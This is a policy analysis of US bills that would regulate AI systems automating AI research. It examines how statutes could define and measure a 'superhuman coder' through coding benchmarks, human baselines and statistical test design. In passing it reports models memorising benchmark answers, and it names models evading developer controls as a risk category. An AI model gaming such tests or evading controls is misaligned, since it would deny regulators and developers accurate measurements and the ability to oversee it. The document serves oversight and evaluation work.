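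Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses AI systems that improve AI. The draft, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI evaluation office within NIST, order companies to "specify" limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into development, and then stay within them. CAISI could also make companies keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

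The SAFE draft therefore concerns how fast AI improves, whereas the superhuman coder is a fixed level of ability. Growth is harder to measure than a level because it takes two measurements, and both contain errors. Suppose a bound prohibited a company's best model from more than doubling its 80% time horizon in six months. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a true doubling could appear as anything from a slight decline to growth of 4.5 times. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, would avoid this problem. A well-specified requirement for human oversight would also be easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether a person approved each training run without deciding how capable the model is.

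The draft is not entirely clear about who would choose the numbers. The companies would "specify" the bounds, while CAISI would decide whether to require them. If CAISI could not reject a generous bound, the companies would set their own trigger.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the bounds would apply from September 2028. Kokotajlo estimates that the automated coder will arrive in spring 2028, in which case the bounds would start too late to warn of it. They would start well before Lifland's median date of mid-2030.

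Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his press release (carried by Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could make a test of AI research ability part of the approval. But because the requirement depends on release, a company that used a superhuman coder only internally could put off seeking approval for a long time.

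The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first on July 23, and that it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require these developers to report critical safety incidents, and large developers to also report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. A summary from Trahan's office (2026) gives a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

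Trahan released a summary of her revision on November 19. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it includes no binding federal safety standards.

Automated AI research would count as an "imminent catastrophic risk" only if an official could show that it was about to lead to a catastrophe. A coding trigger is meant to apply earlier. Lifland thought superintelligence would probably come more than a year after an automated coder, and an official would struggle to call a danger that distant imminent.

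A draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress has the same limitation in a stricter form. According to CNA, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, a list that does not include automated AI research. The Commerce Department would have to predict that a model would cross one of these thresholds and persuade a federal judge.

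The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and Rep. Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it would not cover an internal coding system.

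The broadest trigger is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced on September 3. A summary of the bill quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. The bill combines this definition with a compute figure. If a system must match humans at everything, the definition leaves out a superhuman coder that is mediocre at other tasks. If matching them at one task is enough, it could cover a chess program, unless the compute figure excluded it. Because the bill provides for prison terms, courts would apply the stricter kind of vagueness review, and the definition would need substantial revision to survive it.

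Several other proposals concern AI safety more generally. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Sen. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary incident-reporting system. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a pure standard, so judges would decide after the fact whether a careful company would have automated its research in the same way.

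| Bill | Trigger | What it measures | Who decides | Consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | "when unprompted", can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research | A model's ability, plus the developer's belief about its implications | Commerce designates the models; the developer judges whether to report | Report within 7 days; fines up to $2 million a day | House text dated June 23, without a bill number |
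| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems" | Model behavior and whether it is material | Defense Department guidance, or a "reasonable person" | Report within 7 days, under the contract | Introduced June 2; referred to Senate Armed Services |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | None; asks about ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research | The company's use of AI and the model's ability | NIST, with no threshold | Disclosure on request; evaluation | House text dated August 20, without a bill number |
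| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" | General capability, beside a compute figure | Ultimately a court | Permanent ban; prison terms | Announced September 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Bounds on "rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs; human oversight | Change in capability, inputs, human control | CAISI, perhaps with bounds the companies specify | Limits on development; power to block release | Discussion draft |
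| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Results of evaluations before release | New regulator in Commerce | No release without approval | Introduced December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | "imminent catastrophic risk" | Risk from a company's actions | Commerce Secretary | Suspension or restriction of development | July version in House committee; revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident outside testing | Incidents; training cost and revenue for coverage | Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown; fines up to $20 million a day | In House Homeland Security Committee |

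These texts are unlikely to become law as they stand. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. But on November 29 the full text of Trahan's revision was still not public. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires with the current session, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, which gives them a chance to fix the wording. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

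### Two readings of "materially accelerate"

Suppose a typical research project at an AI company would take 100 days without AI, with 30 days for writing code and 70 days for waiting while experiments run. The company's previous model cut the coding to 12 days, and its new model cuts it to 10. The company and the Commerce Department agree on these numbers. Does the new model "materially accelerate" AI research?

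The department could easily say yes. With AI, coding takes a third of the time, and the whole project takes 80 days instead of 100. Moran's bill also lists "engineering" separately from "research", so tripling the speed of engineering should be enough even if experiments are no faster.

The company could just as easily say no. Its previous model already cut the project to 82 days, so the new one saves only two more, or about 2%. "Materially" must rule out some savings, plausibly including one this small. The company could add that the bill refers to abilities that could "significantly compress timelines", and that the company's timelines depend mainly on how many chips it owns.

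The two sides honestly disagree because they use different baselines, and because one considers only the coding while the other considers the whole project. Both baselines have strange results. If each model is compared with work done without AI, every model after the first one to meet the trigger will meet it too, and the company will file reports that give the government little information. If each model is compared with the previous one, the company could reduce 30 days of coding to nothing through small improvements and never report any of them.

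Even a perfect coder would not shorten the 70 days of experiments, so this company's projects could never go more than about 1.4 times as fast. On the company's reading, a superhuman coder might not "materially accelerate" research. The department's best reply would be that the bill covers a model that can "materially accelerate or automate" the work, and that a perfect coder has certainly automated the engineering. The two sides would then have to argue about how much of the engineering a model has to automate.

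Companies and agencies would also disagree on the numbers. METR's study found a much smaller speedup than Anthropic's internal survey did. A company that preferred not to report could rely on evidence like METR's, and an agency that suspected it of hiding something could rely on evidence like Anthropic's.

If the dispute reached a court, the judge would decide what the phrase means, but might give some weight to the Commerce Department's view. The bill allows the Secretary to issue the regulations needed to carry it out and tells the Secretary to "minimize unnecessary ambiguity" in them. That probably lets Commerce choose a baseline and a number. This grant of authority is weaker than the one in the nuclear safety law that the Supreme Court cited in Loper Bright, because that law expressly let the regulator define the key term. Adding "as the Secretary defines by regulation" after "materially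 accelerate" would settle most of the argument about who defines it.

### The case for broad words

The drafters' wording can reasonably be defended, because a company that is unsure whether its model "materially" accelerates research can file a report, which is less of a burden than a pause. Moran's bill reduces that burden further. A company can file before it knows all the facts and add more later. The report stays confidential, and nobody can use it as evidence against the company in a lawsuit over the underlying event.

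Broad words also last longer than numbers. Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder because of a single new model. If Congress had put his first number into a statute, he would now consider it wrong, and only another act of Congress could change it. Congress seldom moves that fast. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on anything, but four months later Trahan was still rewriting the bill. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, and that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

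The word "material" has also worked in securities law. American companies have to disclose material facts to investors, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court refused to replace that standard with a simple test for when merger talks become material. Companies manage to apply this standard, although they have decades of court decisions and specialist lawyers to guide them.

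Because numbers in a statute can become outdated, an agency should be able to update them, but that is not a reason to leave them out. Gillibrand's bill is a model for this, with broad words in the statute and examples in guidance that the department revises. The investor comparison also fits her bill better than Moran's. Her bill uses "material" as securities law does, to mean important enough to matter to a reasonable person. In Moran's bill, "materially accelerate" refers to the size of a speedup, and a reasonable person doesn't know how large it has to be.

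Careful companies can file when in doubt, but a careless one can adopt the narrow reading and stay silent. If the government fines it, it can argue that it had no fair warning of the broader reading, as General Electric did to escape a fine. The reports would then come mainly from the companies that worried the government least. They might also contain little. Moran's bill requires a description of the capability and when the company discovered it, but does not require the company to disclose how much of its research AI now does. Whitesides's list of disclosures includes that information, and Commerce could require it under Moran's bill, which lets the Secretary add to the reports' contents.

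Broad wording becomes much more dangerous if legislators reuse it in a later law, as they often do with definitions they have already negotiated. A Congress in a hurry might create a power to halt development that applies to a model that can "materially accelerate" AI research. The company in the example would then have a strong reason to fight over whether its new model had saved 2 days or 20.

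## Which tasks and codebases would the test have to name?

If Congress told an agency to define "materially accelerate", or the coding work of AI research in general, the agency would have to choose actual programming tasks. Its choices could decide whether a company had crossed the line, so the rule would have to fix at least five things:

- the range of work that the tasks sample, and how much each kind of work counts;
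- the codebase, down to the exact version;
- the instructions the system receives, and whether it gets any way to check its work;
- the method of grading;
- the date when the agency replaces the tasks, and what it does about a faulty task before then.

The range of work to include is hard to settle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models, describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes, which would normally take two to three days. This is clearly part of the coding work of AI research, but a tester cannot reproduce a live failure across a huge cluster exactly for a second system. A test would have to simulate the failure or leave it out.

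Even ordinary code is tricky to freeze at a past date. Programmers keep their code in repositories that record every change, so a tester who copies a repository to pose an old bug may also copy the later fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on an AI model for science, says its testers had to modify the official setup of a popular coding test because agents could otherwise find the answers in the repository's log. A rule would have to require testers to remove the later history from their copy.

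### The forecasters' ladder

The closest thing to a draft specification is a table that Lifland and Jurkovic published with their 2025 forecast. They assumed that AI would first match the best humans on RE-Bench, a small suite of AI research tasks, and then listed the gaps that would remain between such a system and a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes the requirements of the previous one. The early milestones require AI to complete tasks that take people about a month, across a wide variety of AI research software, with 80% reliability and at human cost and speed. The first two rows mention unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should.

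| Step | What the system must do | Why grading gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Change up to 10,000 lines of code in files totaling up to 20,000 lines, with clear instructions and unit tests | Someone has to write tests for a month of work |
| Complex codebases | Change more than 20,000 lines in files totaling up to 500,000 lines or more | A change can break distant code that the tests do not cover |
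| No outside feedback | Do the same without unit tests, from a vague description | Many different programs could be correct |
| Several projects | Work across linked codebases, such as those for training, experiments and data analysis | A fault in one project may appear only in another |
| The companies' own projects | Do the exact work that leading AI companies are doing | The code and the work are secret and differ by company |

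Each step makes the test more like an engineer's real job but harder for a computer to grade. The third step is probably the worst for a regulator. When the instructions are clear, a tester can write hidden checks that any correct program should pass. But two good engineers given a vague description might build quite different programs, and one program would fail a check written for the other. Schwarz adds that if a task takes a person six months, verifying the AI's output could take about as long.

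An agency might therefore want to stop at the second step, but the test would then cover much less than the milestone. Lifland's median estimates for the remaining steps add up to almost two years of progress at the 2024 rate, and FutureSearch's add up to more than four. FutureSearch thought that removing outside feedback would take 18 months by itself, partly because AI agents relied on it so much. On RE-Bench, agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. A test that stopped early could still support a duty to report, but an AI could pass it before becoming a superhuman coder.

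The line counts would need revising too. The forecasters used them as proxies for complexity and scaled them up from RE-Bench, where a good solution changes about 250 lines in files totaling 500. They reasoned that a month is about 20 times as long as an eight-hour task and arrived at 10,000 changed lines, although 20 times 250 is 5,000. The discrepancy hardly matters in a forecast, but a company contesting a legal threshold would certainly raise it.

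The table's wording for the second step is "files totaling up to >500,000 lines", which could be a maximum or a minimum. The forecasters explain that they count only the files the programmer modifies, but Schwarz, whose firm worked on the same forecast, describes the step as a change to a 500,000-line codebase. A task that modifies files totaling 100,000 lines in a codebase of five million lines would qualify under one of these descriptions but not the other.

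Whichever reading a drafter chose, the rule should count the lines in an accepted human solution, not those in the AI's answer, because an AI system can easily write 20,000 lines where 2,000 would do. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

The forecasters' table also has a row for cost and speed, and a final row for other gaps, whose only milestone is the arrival of a superhuman coder. FutureSearch allowed 15 months for that final row and suspected that communication between agents would be the main difficulty. An honest forecast can include a row for whatever the forecasters failed to think of, but a rule can't test for it.

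### What the existing suites leave out

An agency would probably start from an existing suite of tasks. RE-Bench is the closest in subject, since its tasks resemble what engineers at AI companies do, such as writing scripts to train models. Each task has a scoring function, and people have attempted the tasks for up to eight hours, so an AI's scores can be compared with theirs. But the tasks require little background and no familiarity with a large codebase, and there are only seven, too few to cover every specialty in the milestone's definition.

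METR's suite is much larger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) assembled the first version from RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of very short tasks. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the full HCAST has 189 tasks in machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. This breadth is useful for measuring AI in general, but a company could fairly object that breaking into a website is not part of AI research.

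In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also removed 15 of the old tasks and revised 53, generally because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors. So METR removed or changed 40% of its original tasks within a year. It acknowledged that it had no "rigid selection criteria" and that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

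Long tasks are the main gap. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The forecasters' first step already requires tasks of about 160 hours.

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete jobs by typing computer commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes its 89 tasks as handmade and checked by people. Each has a written instruction, a self-contained software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. This format is a good template for a legal test because it specifies most of what a second tester would need. The content fits less well, since the 16 task categories include games and security, according to *Toward Generalist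 Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). *TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, argues that the tasks in such suites often differ from what developers do.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro take their tasks from real changes to real codebases, which should make them more realistic, but most of the changes are small. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report that 161 of Verified's 500 problems need only one or two changed lines. Pro excludes changes of ten lines or fewer, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. That is roughly a hundredth of the forecasters' first step. The codebases are also mostly general software, such as business applications and developer tools, so neither suite tests much of the work of training AI models.

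### What happened to SWE-bench

SWE-bench is the best-documented case of experts trying to write a fair coding test, and they have had to repair it repeatedly. The original 2023 version used resolved problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The AI receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Two sets of hidden automated tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

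Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500. The resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure for new models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark, covering 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the company found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

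The most common flaw was a test that depended on a detail nobody had asked for. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions don't give that name, so a good fix fails if it uses another. In other problems, the tests cover work the instructions don't ask for. One of these came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its instructions mention only one.

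The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI picked because its model found them hard. That is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 in the whole suite are faulty. Epoch AI had been confident that the rate for the suite was between 5% and 10%, partly because every problem came from a fix that the project's maintainers had accepted, but an accepted fix can still have tests that fit only that fix.

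OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could recite the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the project added in a later release.

These two defects would cause opposite errors in a legal test. Suppose a 2025 rule had set the threshold at 90% of Verified. If about 16% of the problems reject correct work, an excellent coder that had never seen the answers might score only about 84% and never trigger the rule. A weaker model that had memorized more of the original fixes could score above 90% and trigger it.

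SWE-bench Pro was a careful attempt to do better. Deng and colleagues added written requirements to each problem and, where it mattered, told the AI which function names the tests expected. OpenAI recommended the suite in February 2026 but withdrew its recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of them were broken, with overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, or tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

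Even the count of broken tasks varied by reviewer. AI agents working with a human researcher found 200, while a separate group of engineers found 249. The difference is almost 7% of the suite, enough to decide a close case. OpenAI would also be one of the companies subject to a coding trigger. A company facing a pause would have a strong incentive to pay for an audit like this one, and judging by these results, it would probably find real mistakes.

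The suites also go out of date quickly. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores 18 months after the benchmark's release, and the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even an agency that replaced its tasks every year by a fixed method would barely keep up.

Each new set also has to be about as hard as the old one. METR's revision raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, although the model was the same. An agency could guard against this by running several older models on both sets before switching, and adjusting the threshold if their scores differed between the two.

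The rule would also need a procedure for mistakes discovered partway through the year, because dropping a broken task changes the score. If 16 of 500 tasks stopped working and a system had passed all the others, it would score 100% if the 16 were dropped and 96.8% if they were counted as failures. The agency should decide in advance whether to drop such tasks and apply the same decision to every company.

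### Code that passes and code that people accept

A fix can pass every test and still be one that no engineer would want. In March, METR (2026) measured how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the codebases in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI fixes and, for comparison, 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

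The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human work. Sometimes the code was hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, it broke other code or did not solve the problem.

METR cautions that the AI systems got one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Anthropic's report says that many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by mid-2026, so the gap may well have narrowed.

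A regulator would have more trouble with the result for the human fixes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47, although all of them had been added to the projects years earlier. METR adjusted for this by dividing each AI score by the human one, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. An agency could copy this method, but a baseline from 47 fixes is quite uncertain.

An agency that wanted human graders could also ask them an easier question, whether a fix was nearly acceptable. This would reduce the disagreement without hiding the difference between AI and human work. Maintainers judged about 85% of the human fixes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so reviewers seem to disagree mainly about finishing touches. When METR used this lower bar, the AI systems still did about half as well as the automated scores suggested.

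It probably makes sense to run automated tests first and have people review a sample of the code that passes. The rule would have to specify how many reviewers see each answer, what they should ignore, and whether the AI can respond to their comments. It would also need examples of acceptable and unacceptable code, because otherwise each group of reviewers would apply the standards of its own workplace.

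### Published or sealed tasks

Anyone can inspect a published test. A company can run it before the government does, as fair notice would ideally allow, and can find mistakes like the ones in SWE-bench. OpenAI's engineers needed access to both the instructions and the tests to show that the instructions left out a function name. But a published test also ends up in training data, perhaps unintentionally.

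Keeping the tasks secret protects the measurement but also makes the result harder to contest. If the government announced that a system had solved 83% of a secret suite, the company could not tell from the score whether the tests were too weak. Publishing sample tasks would help only if the secret ones were equally good.

American courts have some experience with this problem. In Detroit Edison v. NLRB (1979), a union wanted to see an aptitude test that a power company had used to fill jobs. The Supreme Court refused to make the company give the questions directly to the union, because a leak could have ruined the test. An administrative judge had earlier suggested showing the questions to a psychologist chosen by the union. A company that challenged a coding test could similarly send an outside expert bound to secrecy. The expert would need to run the tests and examine the AI's answers,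 since OpenAI's audit of Pro required five engineers for each suspicious task, as well as AI agents with access to the code.

For SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues published 731 problems and held back 858 similar ones from different codebases. If a model does much better on the public problems than on the private ones, it has probably learned the public ones. An agency could do the same and let companies practice on the public set. It could also publish each private set after retiring it, so that outsiders could check past tests without seeing the current one.

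A company would then have to wait up to a year to contest the agency's decision. That delay is tolerable if the decision requires a report, but before ordering a pause, the agency would have to let the company's expert see the live tasks. A sealed set may also not stay secret for long, because a company that runs the model on its own servers during the test can record every task.

### Open-source code or a company's own

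The choice of codebase can matter more than the choice between two models. SWE-bench Pro includes 276 problems from private code bought from startups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the private ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Under a 40% threshold, both models would have passed on the open-source code and failed on the private code.

Deng and colleagues say the gap shows how hard business codebases are. Some of the gap may also arise because models read the public projects during training. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing public projects whose licenses discourage commercial use, but OpenAI still found a few signs of memorization in Pro, though fewer and milder than in Verified.

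The most realistic codebase for testing a superhuman coder is the one the AI company's own engineers use. An agency could take tasks that those engineers completed after the AI system finished training, so the system could not have seen the answers. The agency should not object if the system had learned the rest of the codebase, because the engineers know it too. Lifland expected AI systems to specialize in a company's projects fairly quickly, partly because fine-tuning a model for a specific use usually doesn't take long.

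But a company's code is one of its most valuable secrets, and the company controls the records from which the agency would choose tasks. Each company would also take a different test. A firm with tidy, well-documented code might cross the threshold a year before a competitor with the same model and a messier codebase. The Sixth Circuit objected to this kind of difference in the crash-test dummy.

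A government could instead buy a private codebase, as SWE-bench Pro did. The training and experiment code of a failed AI startup would be a reasonable choice, and engineers could extend it each year with new projects that they never publish. It would be smaller and less advanced than a leading company's code, so the test would miss some specialized work. That loss seems acceptable for a trigger that applies to several companies, because every company's AI would be tested on the same code. A regulator could still consider a company's own projects as supporting evidence.

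### Superhuman at one task

One apparent way around these difficulties is to choose a single clean task and watch for an extraordinary score. In one such task, Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible, provided the code still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

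Fist and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AI is getting better at the engineering side of AI research, and it is strong evidence of that. Anthropic calls the result superhuman for this part of the work. But the result doesn't show that the AI meets the speed requirement in the definition of a superhuman coder. That requirement is for the AI to do the engineer's job 30 times as fast, whereas the 52 in this experiment is how much faster the finished program runs, and a programmer could take a month to achieve that speedup.

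The task also suits an AI system unusually well. The goal is clear, and the system can time its code after every change and try again as often as its budget allows. The forecasters' third step removes this kind of feedback. Success on this task does not show that the system could turn a vague request into a working data pipeline, or change 20,000 lines without breaking a project that another team depends on. Anthropic reports that Claude's judgment about which goals to choose still has large gaps, in engineering as well as research.

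An agency could reasonably include Anthropic's task in a suite, since its results are easy to check and hard to dispute. But if it were one of 50 equally weighted tasks, raising the result from 3 times to 52 times could change the pass rate by at most two percentage points.

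## What score would count as matching the best engineer?

An agency would also have to say how well an AI system must do on the tasks it chose. A precise version of "as good as the best engineer" might require the system to complete at least 80% of tasks that each take the engineer a month, without taking longer or costing more. An agency could defend other values for each of these numbers, and changing any of them can change whether the same system passes.

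### Where 80% and one month come from

Both numbers appear in the series of milestones that Lifland and Jurkovic published. They chose a month, which they count as 160 working hours, because it "feels roughly right" for the low end of difficult coding projects. They guessed six months for very difficult projects.

Lifland and Jurkovic started with a figure somewhat below 50% and settled on 80%. They started there because METR sets the length of a task by averaging the times of the people who completed it. An AI exactly as skilled as those people would fail some tasks and run over the average time on many others, so if it had to finish within that time, it would succeed slightly less than half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic raised the figure because AI systems have more uneven skills than people. They considered 90% or more for the systems of 2025, but chose 80% because they expected a superhuman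 coder to be more consistent. They add that 80% is convenient because METR already reports it.

This is good enough for a forecast, but a court would expect a fuller explanation from an agency. A fixed percentage also ignores how well people do. If the best engineers finish 95% of the tasks, a system at 80% is clearly worse than they are, but if they finish 60%, it is much better. The agency therefore has to compare the system with the engineers directly.

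### A design from drug trials

Drug regulators often need to know whether one treatment is nearly as good as another. When a disease already has a treatment that saves lives, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so a company tests its new drug against the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the company tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the American regulator's guidance on the method, expresses this as:

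C − T < M

C is the effect of the existing drug, T is the effect of the new one, and M is the margin, which the company must set in advance. The company then calculates a 95% confidence interval for C − T, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. If the top of that range is below M, the new drug is non-inferior.

In a coding test, C would be the engineers' pass rate and T the AI's. Suppose the engineers pass 90% of the tasks, the AI passes 88%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. If the interval for C − T runs from −5 to 9 points, the AI counts as a match. If a test with fewer tasks produces the same scores but an interval from −10 to 14 points, the AI does not count as a match.

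In one of the FDA's examples, a drug counts as non-inferior even though it is definitely worse than the existing one, because the difference is smaller than the margin. A law that used this design would therefore apply to systems slightly worse than the best engineer. That seems right for a trigger, since a company might well replace its engineers with something slightly worse and far cheaper.

The margin is the hardest number to justify. The FDA starts from the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, as measured in past trials, and then usually picks a smaller margin based on clinical judgment about how much of that benefit a new drug must keep. EFSPI, a federation of European pharmaceutical statisticians, criticized this second step in its comments on the FDA's draft as subjective and "probably in many cases not well-understood". Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority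 Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies had also complained that the margin was vague, and that the FDA did not redefine it in the final version. An AI agency would have even less evidence to use, because nobody has measured how far a system can fall short of a company's best engineer and still replace that engineer.

A non-inferiority trial can also make a useless new drug look as good as the existing one if the existing drug didn't work in that trial, perhaps because the patients didn't take it. The FDA therefore requires evidence that the existing drug had its usual effect. In a coding test, an AI could likewise match the engineers because they were tired, badly paid or new to the code.

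### The engineers in the comparison

A rule would have to specify whether "best" means the best engineer at the company, in the industry, or among those willing to take the test. It would also have to specify who chooses them and on what evidence, since a company that hoped to stay below the threshold would nominate its most brilliant engineer, and the agency might settle for whoever was available. Each specialty might need its own expert, because the best person at speeding up training code may be mediocre at data pipelines. The rule would have to set the terms of payment, since an hourly wage rewards slow work, while a bonus for finishing early may produce something closer to an engineer's real speed. It would also have to set how long the engineers get to learn the codebase and how many of them attempt each task. If only one does, a bad month could decide the result, but the average of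 ten engineers would no longer describe the best.

METR's experience suggests that these details matter more than most differences between AI models. METR gives people the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work quickly. It says the resulting times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because a professional already knows the context. Lifland and Jurkovic cite a finding that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders to resolve issues in METR's own code. Schwarz points out that METR's tasks compare AI with "competent" people, not with the best engineer at a leading company. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample of people very small and biased.

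This is one reason Lifland's required time horizon was as high as 10 years, which assumes an extended version of METR's tasks and METR's usual way of timing people. For real work, with the best engineers setting the human times under strong incentives, he thought a horizon of about six months would be enough. The twentyfold difference comes partly from the tasks, which are tidier than real work, and partly from the people being timed.

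Human testers' motivation alone can greatly change an AI's measured time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring AI against the success rates of METR's human testers instead of a fixed 50% or 80%. It acknowledges that METR has played down those rates because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. A related post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, finds that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon under this method would be only 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks.

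### How many tasks the test would need

Suppose the agency keeps the 80% bar and wants to prove that a system is above it. The agency has to choose how often it will accept two kinds of mistake. Let the chance of a wrong finding be 5% when the system's true pass rate is exactly 80%, and let the test detect a system that is truly better 80% of the time. Statisticians call the first figure a 5% one-sided error and the second 80% power. The number of tasks is then approximately:

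n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the bar, p₁ is the system's true pass rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for 5% error and 80% power. For a true rate of 90%, the numerator is 0.658 + 0.252 = 0.910. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 82.9, so the test needs 83 tasks. For a true rate of 85%, the same steps give 368 tasks, because the distance to the bar is half as large.

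If three engineers each spend a month on every task, the test soon requires an enormous amount of human work. The costs below assume $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for skilled programmers, although the best engineers at AI companies earn far more.

| True pass rate | Tasks needed | Human work | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32 | 8 person-years | $2.3 million |
| 90% | 83 | 21 person-years | $6.0 million |
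| 85% | 368 | 92 person-years | $26.5 million |

A government could afford any of these sums, but it would struggle to find the engineers. A team of 30 would need more than eight months to do the work for 83 tasks. The agency could do this work before any system came close to the threshold, and it could reuse the results for every company until it replaced the tasks.

The agency also does not know the true rate in advance, so it cannot know whether 83 tasks will be enough. To prove that its true rate is above 80%, a system would need to pass 73 of the 83 tasks, or 88%.

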